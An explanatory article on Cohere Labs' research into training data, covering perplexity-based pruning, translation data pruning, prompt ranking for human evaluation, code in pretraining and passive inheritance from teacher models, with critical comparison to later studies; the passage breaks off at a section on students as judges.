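# Cohere Labs' research on training data, synthetic data and what models inherit from other models

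## Background and the first studies: removing and ranking data, 2023 to 2024

Cohere Labs is the research lab of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses. It grew out of for.ai, a research collaboration that a group of friends and engineers started in 2017. Two of them, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, later co-founded Cohere. According to Cohere Labs, the group returned in June 2022 as a dedicated lab called Cohere For AI and took its current name in April 2025. Sara Hooker, previously at Google DeepMind, led the lab from 2022. Marzieh Fadaee, a staff research scientist at the lab, succeeded her in September 2025, with oversight from Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*.

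A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers train it in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In finetuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, often of prompts with answers. Since 2023, Cohere Labs has studied how the choice of data at these stages shapes the model. It began with which existing text to keep and moved on to synthetic data, which is training data that a model generates. The model that generates the data is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is called the student.

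Studies of data selection need a random baseline, which is a model trained on a random sample of the same pool. Without one, researchers can't tell whether the selection method helped or whether any sample of that size would have done as well.

### Pruning web text by perplexity

Developers have long cleaned web text with hand-written rules that drop repetitive pages, pages full of special characters and pages from blocked sites. These rules remove obvious junk but do not rank the ordinary pages that remain. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to do this with data pruning, which means scoring every example in the dataset and training only on those whose scores fall in a chosen range.

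Their main score was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A reference model, separate from the model in training, reads a passage and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss on the token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over the passage's n tokens:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(token | the tokens before it) )

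An average loss of 3 per token gives a perplexity of e³, or about 20. This is loosely the uncertainty of picking each token from 20 equally likely ones. An average loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7, so the text was easier for the model to predict.

Marion and colleagues compared this with two scores that take more compute. EL2N, short for "error L2-norm", comes from computer vision. At each token, it measures the distance between the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary and the right answer, which would put all the probability on the correct token. They computed it from models early in training, because a large error at that point may indicate an example that takes longer to learn. For the memorization score, they gave the reference model the first 32 tokens of a passage, had it generate the next 32, and measured the share that matched the original exactly.

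For each score, the researchers ranked the passages and kept the bottom, middle or top 10, 30, 50 or 70%. Keeping the "middle 50%" by perplexity means removing the quarter of passages that were easiest for the reference model to predict and the quarter that were hardest.

The pool was 7.6 billion tokens from the May 2022 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Rule-based filters had already cleaned it, so the experiments tested what pruning adds to ordinary cleaning. Most of the trained models had 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and some had 1.5 billion. The largest reference model had 52 billion. The measure of performance was each trained model's perplexity on 266 million held-out tokens from the same cleaned snapshot.

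The best method ranked the data using scores from the 52-billion-parameter model and kept the middle of the ranking. Test perplexity was 0.97% lower with half the data than with all of it, and 0.80% lower with 30% of the data. These margins are small. If the full dataset gave a perplexity of 20, the middle half would give about 19.8. Pruning by EL2N or memorization never beat the full dataset and did about as well as random pruning.

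Keeping the easiest text, meaning the most predictable, gave the worst results. Samples in the paper's appendix suggest why. The passages most predictable to the largest reference model look like website terms of use, which recur almost word for word across the web. Earlier projects had used perplexity mainly to remove the hardest text, which they considered unnatural language, so the harm from keeping the easiest text was a new finding.

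The choice of reference model also mattered. The best result with a 52-billion-parameter reference model was 2.2% better than the best with a 124-million-parameter one. Given the 0.97% gain, this implies that pruning with the small reference model made the trained model slightly worse than no pruning. Among small reference models, one trained on Wikipedia selected data that gave 0.69% better results than data selected by one trained on Common Crawl.

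### How much the pruning gained

The abstract of *When Less is More* ends with the suggestion that developers can remove most pretraining data without losing performance. For the 124-million-parameter models, removing data did not reduce training compute, because each model trained for 8,000 steps, or about 33 billion tokens, regardless of dataset size. A model trained on the full pool went through it 4.4 times. A model trained on half the pool went through its share almost nine times, and one trained on 30% of the pool went through its share more than fourteen times.

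Scoring the data took further computation. A common rule of thumb is that a model uses two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. By that rule, one reading of the pool by the 52-billion-parameter model takes roughly thirty times as much computation as fully training one of the small models. A developer can spread this computation over many models by reusing the scores, but at the scale of these experiments pruning used more computation than it saved.

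In the runs at 1.5 billion parameters, perplexity pruning improved on the full dataset by up to 1.5%. Part of that gain may reflect a weak unpruned run, because random pruning also beat the full dataset at some pruning levels, and discarding text at random should not help a model. Random pruning is therefore the fairer baseline, and perplexity pruning beat it at every level.

Lower perplexity is also only a proxy for usefulness. Marion and colleagues finetuned some of their models on six tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The table below gives the accuracy in percent without pruning, followed by the best accuracy each score reached at any of the four pruning levels.

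| GLUE task | No pruning | Perplexity | Memorization | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 78.15 | 78.40 | 78.52 | 79.17 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 64.32 | 65.36 | 65.89 | 66.46 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 76.55 | 76.82 | 76.51 | 77.47 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 65.40 | 66.74 | 66.03 | 68.63 |
| RTE (does one text imply another) | 49.69 | 51.17 | 50.39 | 51.95 |
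| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 51.56 | 53.44 | 54.38 | 55.31 |

In Marion and colleagues' results, EL2N has the highest score on all six tasks, although it did no better than random selection on test perplexity. This contradicts their discussion, where they write that memorization did best on SST2 and WNLI, and perplexity on QQP and QNLI. The model with the best test perplexity, trained on the middle 50% of the data, averages 64.4 across the six tasks, compared with 64.3 without pruning.

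The safest reading is that these tests could not separate the methods, so they don't show that EL2N is the best either. The comparison with the unpruned model favors all three scores, because each is represented by the best of four pruning levels, while the baseline is a single model. On RTE and WNLI, which have two possible answers, every model is near 50% accuracy, about what guessing would give. EL2N's accuracy on QNLI is 67.0% with 70% of the data, 62.4% with 50% and 68.6% with 30%, which is too erratic to look like an effect of pruning.

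### What later work did to the finding

Within a year, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, including Max Marion, addressed the objection about computation. *Perplexed by Perplexity* (2024) tested whether a small reference model could choose data for a larger one. In the version presented at a 2025 conference, they scored the data with a 125-million-parameter model and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the data they kept. The larger model's average score on downstream tasks rose by up to 2.04, and it matched a model trained on the unpruned data in up to 1.45 times fewer training steps. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 paper had, because it covers task performance and computation as well as data. It also goes against the 2023 result that small scorers choose poorly.

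A much smaller experiment points the same way. In *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024), a 125-million-parameter model trained on about 3 billion tokens of web text reached a perplexity of 90.2 on an outside test set. With 40% of the data gone by perplexity pruning, it reached 84.2. With 40% gone at random, it got worse, to 93.7. So the good showing of random pruning in Marion and colleagues' larger runs is not a general rule. (The new score that the paper proposes, based on information entropy, did better than perplexity at every level.)

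Perplexity filters remain in use, mostly in a gentler form. *SynthCoder* (2025), which presents a code-completion model, discards only the lowest and highest 5% of examples by perplexity. It redoes the scoring for each family of base models because a text that is easy for one model may be hard for another. Running a neural network over an entire web crawl is slow, so *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) offers a faster substitute.

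Much of the work on selecting pretraining data has gone into classifiers that learn to recognise good text from examples. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) explains that these usually take Wikipedia or similar pages as positive examples and spam as negative ones. Such classifiers can throw out good text in dialect or colloquial language, according to the same survey. Perplexity rankings don't need a human definition of quality, but they depend on what text was already familiar to the reference model. Some methods combine the two approaches. One method, covered in *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), identifies web domains where a model's perplexity correlates with its benchmark errors, then trains a fast classifier to find similar pages. Work on classifiers continued in 2026, when *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining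 Data Selection* (2026) tested them by training 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens each.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) questioned whether filtering helps, which all of this work assumes. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of raw Common Crawl. The loosest filter, which only required a few common English words, kept 50.4% of the text. The strictest followed the full recipe of DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered open dataset, and kept 2.1%. They trained models of increasing size on each version and on the raw text, for increasingly long runs that repeated the same data many times.

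A 15-million-parameter model trained on the raw text looked unlikely ever to catch up with models of the same size trained on four of the five filtered versions. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the raw text overtook those trained on any of the five once training had gone on long enough. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than without them, except when the shuffled text outweighed the real text eight to one, and that run was still improving when it stopped. Their explanation is that a model can still learn from shuffled documents which words occur together.

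Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, training on raw text could start to beat training on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations. Filtering still helps below that amount of compute, which by the rule of thumb above is about 700 times what a trillion-parameter model would need for one pass over all 240 trillion tokens.

None of the five filters ranks text by perplexity, and the raw pool contained the spam and foreign-language pages that Marion and colleagues' rules had thinned out beforehand, so this isn't a direct retest. It does suggest limits to the 2023 result, since a 124-million-parameter model is small enough that difficult or messy text may hurt it more than it helps. Mohri and colleagues also cite Muennighoff and colleagues' earlier finding that repeating data brings diminishing returns after about four passes. Marion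 and colleagues' pruned models made nine passes or more and still did slightly better, which is evidence that the data was well selected. Perplexity pruning therefore remains a way to get more from limited computation, but the broader suggestion that most web text is dispensable looks wrong for large models that train for long enough.

### Pruning translation data by how perplexity changes

*Critical Learning Periods* (Chimoto, Gala and colleagues, 2024) pruned machine translation data by how quickly a model learns each sentence pair. A single perplexity score measures only how hard a text is for a finished model. The paper's method, Checkpoints Across Time, trains a translation model on all the data for five passes and records the perplexity of each sentence pair after the first and the fifth. It keeps the pairs whose perplexity fell the most. The method needs no outside model, which matters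 for languages that have no good ones.

With half of the 3.8 million English–German pairs removed, the method kept 99% of the full-data translation score. It also came close to the full-data score with French. Here pruning did shorten training, from four and a half hours to about three with half the data, not counting the initial passes.

A method that beats random selection on one dataset can do worse than random on another. Chimoto and colleagues removed 90% of the sentence pairs from the complete datasets and measured BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. On German news, their method scored 40.3, against 38.8 for random selection and 42.6 for the full data. On a Swahili test set, it scored only 20.3, nine points below random selection. Selecting pairs with LaBSE, a model that checks whether two sentences in different languages match in meaning, gave a score of 33.6 on the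 Swahili set, better than the full data, but only 9.2 on German news. The researchers attribute such differences to the datasets, since software had collected and paired the Swahili sentences automatically.

### Ranking prompts for human evaluation

The idea that some examples carry more information than others also applies to testing. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) wanted to spend less on human evaluation, in which annotators read two models' answers to a prompt and choose the better one or declare a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. (Many later studies replace the annotator with an LLM judge, a language model that decides which answer is better.) A tie costs as much as a verdict but gives little information about which model is better, so Boubdir and colleagues tried to put the prompts least likely to produce ties first.

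Their ranking needs only the probabilities that each model gave to the tokens of its own answer. They scale each list of probabilities to add up to 1 and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lists:

KL = Σ pᴬ · log( pᴬ / pᴮ )

Here pᴬ and pᴮ are the values for models A and B at the same position in their answers. Identical lists give a score of 0. For three-token answers, the lists 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 give about 0.27. Annotators get the prompts with the highest divergence first. KL divergence normally compares two distributions over the same set of outcomes, but here the two models may have written different words at each position. The score is best treated as a rough signal that the models behaved differently, and judged by its results.

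Ranking by KL divergence worked well when the two models came from the same family. For the 3- and 11-billion-parameter versions of Google's Flan-T5, the top fifth of the ranking contained 54.64% fewer ties than a random order. For the 7- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Databricks' Dolly, it contained 22.36% fewer. Cross-entropy, a simpler score, was nearly as effective on Flan-T5, with a 51.15% reduction, but reduced ties by only 6.83% on Dolly.

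The advantage mostly disappeared when the models came from different families. When the larger Flan-T5 was compared with the larger Dolly, ranking by KL divergence produced 1.4% more ties than a random order in the top fifth, while ranking by cross-entropy produced 9.85% fewer. KL divergence helped somewhat when MPT was compared with Falcon. Boubdir and colleagues point out that unrelated models tie less often, which leaves fewer ties to avoid. They also had to rescale the probabilities to make different families comparable.

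They argue that the ranking also lets an evaluator stop early. Using 30% of the annotations, taken in random order, Elo ratings (a scoring system from chess) put the wrong model ahead in both within-family contests. Using the same share in the paper's ranked order put the right one ahead. This is a real advantage for Flan-T5, where the final gap was 65 points. The final Dolly ratings were 1,403 and 1,397, which predicts a win rate of about 51% for the higher-rated model, so neither was clearly better.

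Stopping early also biases the results. Prompts on which two models differ sharply are not representative of what users ask, so a win rate from the top of the ranking alone would exaggerate the gap between the models. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge this bias and recommend using the method to decide which prompts to annotate first on a fixed budget, not which ones to drop.

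## Does code in pretraining help with other tasks? The 2024 study and later evidence

Developers must decide how much of each kind of text to include in a model's pretraining data, and some have given computer code a growing share. Code made up 4.5% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3, although both are general-purpose models. Many practitioners believed that code also improves a model's handling of ordinary language, but few had tested this in controlled experiments. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues pretrained 64 models to test it in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, which was released in August 2024 and published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

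### How the study worked

The models had 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. Their text came from SlimPajama, a cleaned open dataset, minus its GitHub and Stack Exchange pages. Most of the code came from The Stack, a collection of public GitHub code. Aryabumi and colleagues measured four abilities:

- Reasoning: average accuracy on 11 language tests, such as choosing the right ending for a story or working out what a pronoun refers to. None of them is a maths test.
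- World knowledge: the average score on two sets of factual questions.
- Code: the share of short Python functions that the model wrote correctly at the first attempt.
- Open-ended answers: win rates on 200 prompts unrelated to code, with Cohere's own Command-R+ as the LLM judge.

The researchers compared four recipes, each with 400 billion training tokens. "Text only" contained no code, and "half code" mixed code and text equally throughout. For the first 200 billion tokens, "half code, then text" used the equal mix, while "code, then text" used code. Both then switched to mostly text, keeping 10% code to avoid an abrupt change.

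The models then went through cooldown, the last phase of pretraining, in which developers switch to higher-quality data and lower the learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the model). Cooldown commonly takes 20% of training, according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025). Aryabumi and colleagues used a shorter cooldown of 40 billion tokens of high-quality text, maths, code and instructions. Code made up 20% of these tokens.

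The table gives the scores of the 470-million-parameter models before and after cooldown with code.

| Recipe | Tokens before cooldown | Reasoning | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400B text | 49.0 → 54.1 | 9.5 → 11.1 | 0.4 → 4.4 |
| Half code | 200B text, 200B code | 51.8 → 53.2 | 8.1 → 11.1 | 9.0 → 8.4 |
| Half code, then text | 280B text, 120B code | 53.0 → 54.9 | 9.9 → 10.9 | 4.8 → 5.8 |
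| Code, then text | 180B text, 220B code | 53.3 → 52.1 | 9.5 → 10.3 | 4.1 → 7.5 |

Before cooldown, the model trained on half code and then on text beat the text-only model by a relative 8.2% on reasoning and 4.2% on knowledge, or 4 points and 0.4 points in absolute terms. The abstract also reports a twelvefold gain in code, from 0.4 to 4.8. A model that has seen almost no code can write almost none, so nearly any improvement on that baseline is a large multiple.

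### How much code

In a separate experiment, Aryabumi and colleagues trained six 470-million-parameter models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, with 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% code. Because the total was fixed, models trained on more code were trained on less text.

With 25% code, reasoning was 3.4% better than with none, the best result of the six mixes, but knowledge was 3.4% worse. Reasoning held up until code reached 75% of the data, but by then knowledge had fallen by 31%. With only code, reasoning was 18.3% worse than with none, and knowledge had fallen by 86%. Scores on the coding tests rose steadily with the share of code.

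The order of the data explains the apparent conflict with the recipe experiment, where a model with 30% code overall gained on knowledge. The proportions experiment kept the same mix throughout training. The only recipe with a constant mix of code and text, half code throughout, also did worse on knowledge, scoring 8.1 against 9.5 for text only. The half-code-then-text recipe scored 7.4 after its first stage and rose to 9.9 during the text stage. The code-then-text recipe matched the text-only model on knowledge with less than half as much text. In both experiments, training on a constant mix of code and text reduced a small model's factual knowledge, and the recipes suggest that a long final stage of text can restore it.

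### Better code, and code at the end

Aryabumi and colleagues also tested how code quality affects performance, first in models trained only on code. Replacing 10% of the web code with synthetic Python problems with formally verified solutions raised reasoning scores by 9% and code scores by 44.9%. Replacing 15% with GitHub issues, Stack Exchange threads and notebooks that mix code with explanations raised reasoning scores by 6.3% but lowered code scores by 9.4%. Replacing 20% with markup such as Markdown and HTML raised reasoning scores by 2.8% and lowered code scores by 15.7%.

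The result for synthetic code is striking because the dataset had only 3.2 billion tokens. It made up 10% of the 200 billion training tokens, so the model went through it about six times. However, the coding tests and all the synthetic problems are in Python, while Python made up under 10% of the web code files. Part of the 44.9% gain may therefore come from more practice in Python. The dataset is also proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment or check whether the problems resemble the test questions. In the more realistic setting, where the model trained first on data that was half code and then on text, adding the synthetic problems raised reasoning by only 2% and code by 35%.

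Including 20% code in the cooldown data improved the model trained first on a half-code mix and then on text by 3.6% on reasoning, 10.1% on knowledge and 20% on code. Cooldown without code raised knowledge by 3.1% but did not improve reasoning or code, which suggests that the larger gains came from the code.

After the same cooldown with code, the text-only model trailed the model trained on half code then text by only 0.8 points on reasoning and was 0.2 points ahead on knowledge. Apart from coding ability, the 120 billion tokens of code in the earlier stages had therefore added very little that a short cooldown could not supply. The paper's table has no text-only model that went through cooldown without code, so it is unclear how much of the catching up came from the cooldown's 8 billion tokens of code and how much from its better text.

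### How well the numbers hold up

Some of the percentages in the paper don't match its table. The paper says that on world knowledge, the model trained on half code and then text scores 21% higher than the one trained on code and then text, and 4.1% higher than the text-only model. But the table gives the last two the same score, 9.5, so the lead over each is about 4%. The 21% is close to the 22% lead over the model trained on half code throughout, so the authors may have confused that model with the code-then-text one. The paper also puts the reasoning gain from half code throughout at 3.2%, while the table implies 5.7%.

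A more serious problem is that the text-only baseline looks weak. A model trained on half code scored 52.0 on reasoning after 200 billion tokens. In the proportions experiment, which ran for the same number of tokens, no mix beat the text-only model by more than 3.4%. If the two experiments used the same tests and the same code, the text-only model must have scored at least 50.3 after 200 billion tokens. Yet the baseline scored 49.0 after 400 billion. Twice the training should not make a model worse, so either the set-ups differed or the baseline was an unlucky run. Against a baseline of 50.3, the gain from training on half code and then text would be about 5%, not 8.2%. The paper reports no repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance, and no control model that went through the same two stages without any code.

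The evidence from the larger models is weaker than the abstract implies. Aryabumi and colleagues write that they trained the same variants at 2.8 billion parameters, but their discussion of the results compares only the three that contain code. Without a score for a text-only model of that size, it doesn't show how much code adds. On language tasks, the models trained on half code and then text, or on code and then text, still beat the model trained on half code throughout, by 6.1% and 6.9% respectively. Making the half-code-then-text model six times larger raised its reasoning score by 5.3%, less than the 8.2% credited to code at the smaller size. This could mean that code has a very strong effect, or that these tests are not very sensitive to real improvements.

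The win rates add little evidence. After cooldown, the model trained on half code and then on text won 37.7% of comparisons with the text-only model and lost 33.7%. On 200 prompts that is roughly 75 wins to 67, and if the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The judge was also an LLM from the same company as the models, and LLM judges have biases.

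### Two other controlled comparisons

Before 2024, few researchers had trained models to test the effect of code. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with PanGu, an existing model of the same size trained on text alone. The model trained with code did better on all six tests, including analogies (36.1% against 32.2%) and questions from China's judicial exam (28.7% against 27.0%). They concluded that code in pretraining improves general reasoning with almost no harm elsewhere. Adding code in finetuning instead gave mixed results.

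The gains are hard to attribute to code. On science questions, the difference was 0.13 points. The logic scores of 36.36% and 40.90% fit 8 and 9 correct answers out of 22, a gain of one question. The two models also used different vocabularies, and the one with code trained on more data. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) put its total at about 42 billion tokens, compared with 26.5 billion for the other model.

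Petty and colleagues designed their own study, published in a journal in 2025, to avoid this problem. They trained 374-million-parameter models in two settings. In the "competitive" setting, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens and code replaced text, as in the Cohere study. In the "additive" setting, every model saw the same 132 billion tokens of text, plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. They compared these models with text-only models trained on the same total number of tokens. The additive setting tests whether code itself does harm or does so only by displacing text. They trained each mixture five times with different random seeds.

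Code helped with arithmetic, and more so as the numbers got longer. When code replaced text, the benefit peaked at 40 to 50% code. Code also helped models translate sentences into logical formulas with unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts. On the harder items of one such test, the fitted trend rose 14.7 points from no code to all code. Code had little effect on how well the models balanced their brackets, which the researchers had suspected was the only reason for the improvement.

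Models with more code did worse at other tasks, including turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared meaning of word parts, interpreting indirect answers and recalling general knowledge. These losses appeared even when code was added without removing any text, so a reduction in the amount of text can't explain them. On BigBench, a broad collection of language tests, code significantly increased the spread of results across tasks and improved the top quarter. The change in the average was not significant in the setting that Petty and colleagues report in detail, although they describe the overall effect as beneficial.

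These results fit the Cohere study better than its headline suggests. In both, a constant mix with more code reduced factual knowledge. The Cohere study's average over 11 reasoning tests may also combine gains on some tests with losses on others. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and curated sources, and found this pattern in small models. At 240 million parameters, a mixture that improved one benchmark often hurt others of the same kind, while at 1 billion such benchmarks tended to improve together. Rankings from pretraining also carried over only moderately after finetuning, with average correlations of 0.49 and 0.59 at the two sizes.

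*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares the design choices and test scores of 92 existing open models with up to 110 billion parameters. It suggests that around 15 to 25% code is a compromise between performance on language and coding tasks. These models span a much wider range of sizes than those in the experiments, but the result is a correlation, and developers who use a lot of code may differ in other ways too.

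### What it is about code that helps

One explanation is that code teaches structure. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* by damaging code in different ways and finetuning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each version. They ran 3,331 experiments. Some versions had their spacing removed, or had keywords such as "if" and "return" replaced with nonsense words. Others had misleading comments or meaningless variable names.

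Corrupting the code's structure lowered performance more than corrupting its meaning, especially on maths and coding tasks. Pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code, and even corrupted code remained competitive if its surface patterns survived. This suggests that the models benefit from orderly steps, whether or not the code runs. But all of these models were already pretrained, so the experiments show the effect of finetuning on code, which may differ from the effect of including code in pretraining.

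Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) challenge the Cohere study most directly in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They pretrained models on a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and separated pure code, stripped of comments and explanations, from documents that mix code with prose. They then replaced the pure code with more of the other data. The model trained with pure code was much better at programming than the one without it, but scored 14.38% lower on maths on average. The loss was concentrated in hard problems, with scores 22.64% lower on MATH, which uses competition problems, and 47.16% lower on OlympiadBench. On GSM8K, which uses school-level word problems, the model with pure code was 0.4% ahead. Its scores on two commonsense tests were just over 2% lower.

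Zhao and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to mixed documents, noting that the Cohere study counted markup as code and that web pages in markup contain much ordinary knowledge. The Cohere results lend this some support. Over half of the markup files were Markdown, a format for lightly formatted prose, and both markup and the mix of notebooks, issues and forum threads led to better reasoning than plain code did.

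The model without code had more maths to learn from, however, because maths was one of the categories that expanded to fill the gap. The 14.38% therefore measures what a developer gives up by using part of a fixed budget for code, and does not show that code damages mathematical ability. It also does not refute the 8.2%, because the Cohere average contains no maths tests.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell code from other text and used it to find maths documents that are laid out like code. They gave these documents a larger share of the maths data without increasing the total. Average maths scores rose by 17.56%, while coding scores fell by about 1%. This result agrees with Waheed and colleagues' finding about structure. However, the selected documents were also long and full of worked steps, which may matter more than their layout.

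Code may help more specifically with calling software tools, which requires output in a strict format. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) compared two small Spanish-language security models. The smaller one, whose pretraining data was about 65% code and technical text, wrote valid tool calls in all six trials. The larger one, trained mainly on web text, wrote none until it was finetuned further. The models also differed in size and training schedule, so the result is only suggestive.

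Developers can now do more than include a fixed share of code in pretraining. Many add a stage between pretraining and finetuning that, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), mixes general text with specialised material such as code, maths and instructions. For learning code itself, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that models used code data almost ten times as efficiently when it was placed at the end of pretraining as they did in ordinary finetuning. Developers can also add worked reasoning directly, and *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), from NVIDIA and three universities, reports an average gain of 11% from including a wide variety of reasoning patterns in pretraining.

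Some recent open models use less code than the 25% that gave the best reasoning score in the Cohere experiment. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) lists the share of code in the main stage of pretraining as 12.0% for SmolLM3, 7.1% for OLMo3 and 6.1% for Marin.

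## What a student takes from its teacher: passive inheritance, from 2024

The pruning and code studies dealt mostly with text that people had written. By 2024, many developers were finetuning models on synthetic data, usually answers from a stronger model, because good human answers are expensive. A developer picks a teacher for the quality of its answers, but the student may also acquire other traits. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) named this side effect passive inheritance and measured it in *LLM See, LLM Do*. The second half of their paper covers active inheritance, which means choosing synthetic examples so that the student acquires a particular trait. The paper came out in July 2024 and was published that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

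### Six students, before and after

The teachers were Meta's LLaMa2-7B and Mistral AI's larger Mixtral-8x7B. Each generated answers to 52,000 prompts from Alpaca, a general set of instructions not designed to provoke biased or toxic answers. The researchers then finetuned three students (the two teachers and LLaMa2-13B) on each set of answers. Two of the six pairings were therefore self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own output.

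To compare the students before and after, the lab built and released a profiling toolkit with more than 26 measures in four groups:

- Text: the length, reading difficulty and lexical diversity (variety of vocabulary) of answers to 100 prompts.
- Social bias: three tests of stereotyping. One of them, BBQ, includes questions that the accompanying text leaves open. A score of 0 means that the model's answers don't lean towards or against a stereotype.
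- Toxicity: 25 completions for each of 300 highly toxic text openings. "Maximum toxicity" is the score of the worst of the 25, averaged over the openings.
- Calibration: how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The paper's results tables contain no scores for this group.

The table shows some of the results. Reading difficulty is the Gunning-Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. General performance is the average score on seven commonsense and reasoning tests.

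| Student | Teacher | Length in tokens | Reading difficulty | Lexical diversity | Maximum toxicity | General performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | none | 197 | 12.9 | 56.4 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| LLaMa2-7B | itself | 191 | 12.7 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 61.1 |
| LLaMa2-7B | Mixtral | 330 | 13.8 | 55.8 | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| LLaMa2-13B | none | 199 | 12.4 | 55.2 | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| LLaMa2-13B | LLaMa2-7B | 257 | 12.2 | 62.4 | 79.7 | 62.1 |
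| LLaMa2-13B | Mixtral | 285 | 13.5 | 58.7 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| Mixtral | none | 148 | 13.8 | 55.5 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| Mixtral | LLaMa2-7B | 346 | 12.9 | 56.2 | 86.5 | 65.6 |
| Mixtral | itself | 134 | 14.6 | 64.4 | 71.1 | 69.4 |

Length changed most. Mixtral's answers more than doubled in length after it trained on LLaMa2-7B's answers. The paper reports the same for LLaMa2-7B trained on Mixtral's answers, but the table shows a 68% increase.

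Maximum toxicity rose by about 8% or more in five of the six students. After training on LLaMa2-7B's answers, Mixtral produced at least one toxic completion for 99.3% of openings, up from 69.7%. This relative increase of just over 40% was the largest in any toxicity measure.

General performance rose or fell by less than two points in five students, so a developer who checked only standard benchmarks would have missed most of these changes. Mixtral trained on LLaMa2-7B's answers was again the exception, losing 4.6 points.

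Shimabucoro and colleagues observe that self-distilled students changed less than the others. That holds for length, and mostly for toxicity, but not for lexical diversity, where self-distilled Mixtral had the largest change, at 16%. A model has little new to learn from its own output, so such changes probably come from the finetuning procedure. Finetuning may also explain part of the change in the other students, which is a reason for caution about the size of those effects, particularly as the tables give a single number per model with no error range.

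### Is "inheritance" the right word?

All four students trained on another model's answers became wordier and more toxic than they had been before training, and more so than their teachers. They therefore did not come to resemble their teachers in length or toxicity, as the word "inheritance" suggests they would. The content of the data can't explain this alone, because after training on Mixtral's answers, LLaMa2-7B wrote 330 tokens on average while Mixtral itself wrote 134.

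Reading difficulty is a much better example of inheritance, although the paper dismisses the change as small. LLaMa2-7B's score rose from 12.9 to Mixtral's 13.8 after training on Mixtral's answers, and Mixtral's fell from 13.8 to 12.9 after training on LLaMa2-7B's. LLaMa2-13B also came close to Mixtral's score after training on its answers, but training on LLaMa2-7B's answers did not move it towards that model's score.

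The results on social bias are mixed. When LLaMa2-13B trained on LLaMa2-7B's answers, its BBQ score for disability rose from 7.71% to 13.88%, even though the teacher scored 5.66%. LLaMa2-7B became less biased on gender, religion and disability after training on answers from Mixtral, which was more biased on all three. But when Mixtral trained on LLaMa2-7B's answers, its scores moved towards the teacher's in all six BBQ categories, and their sum fell from 68.3 to 43.6, close to the teacher's 41.5.

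"Passive inheritance" is therefore a label for unplanned changes in the student, only some of which come from the teacher. For toxicity, Shimabucoro and colleagues point to another explanation, which comes from earlier work by Qi and colleagues: finetuning on harmless, useful data such as Alpaca can make a model forget its safety training. Mixtral's toxicity rose by 9% after finetuning on its own outputs, which supports this explanation because no other model was involved.

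Forgetting is unlikely to explain all of the change in toxicity. LLaMa2-7B became 10% less toxic after training on its own answers. Mixtral's maximum toxicity rose by 5.9 points after training on its own answers and by 21.3 points after training on LLaMa2-7B's, so the source of the data mattered. A student may have to change more to fit unfamiliar text and so lose more of its safety training, even if the text contains nothing toxic. Finetuning the same students on human answers to the same prompts would have helped separate these effects, but the study has no such comparison.

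### Students as judges

Shimabucoro and colleagues also tested whether training on synthetic data changes a model's preferences when it acts as a judge. They had LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral judge pairs of answers to 805 prompts, before and after finetuning. About 2,500 human annotations served as a neutral reference.

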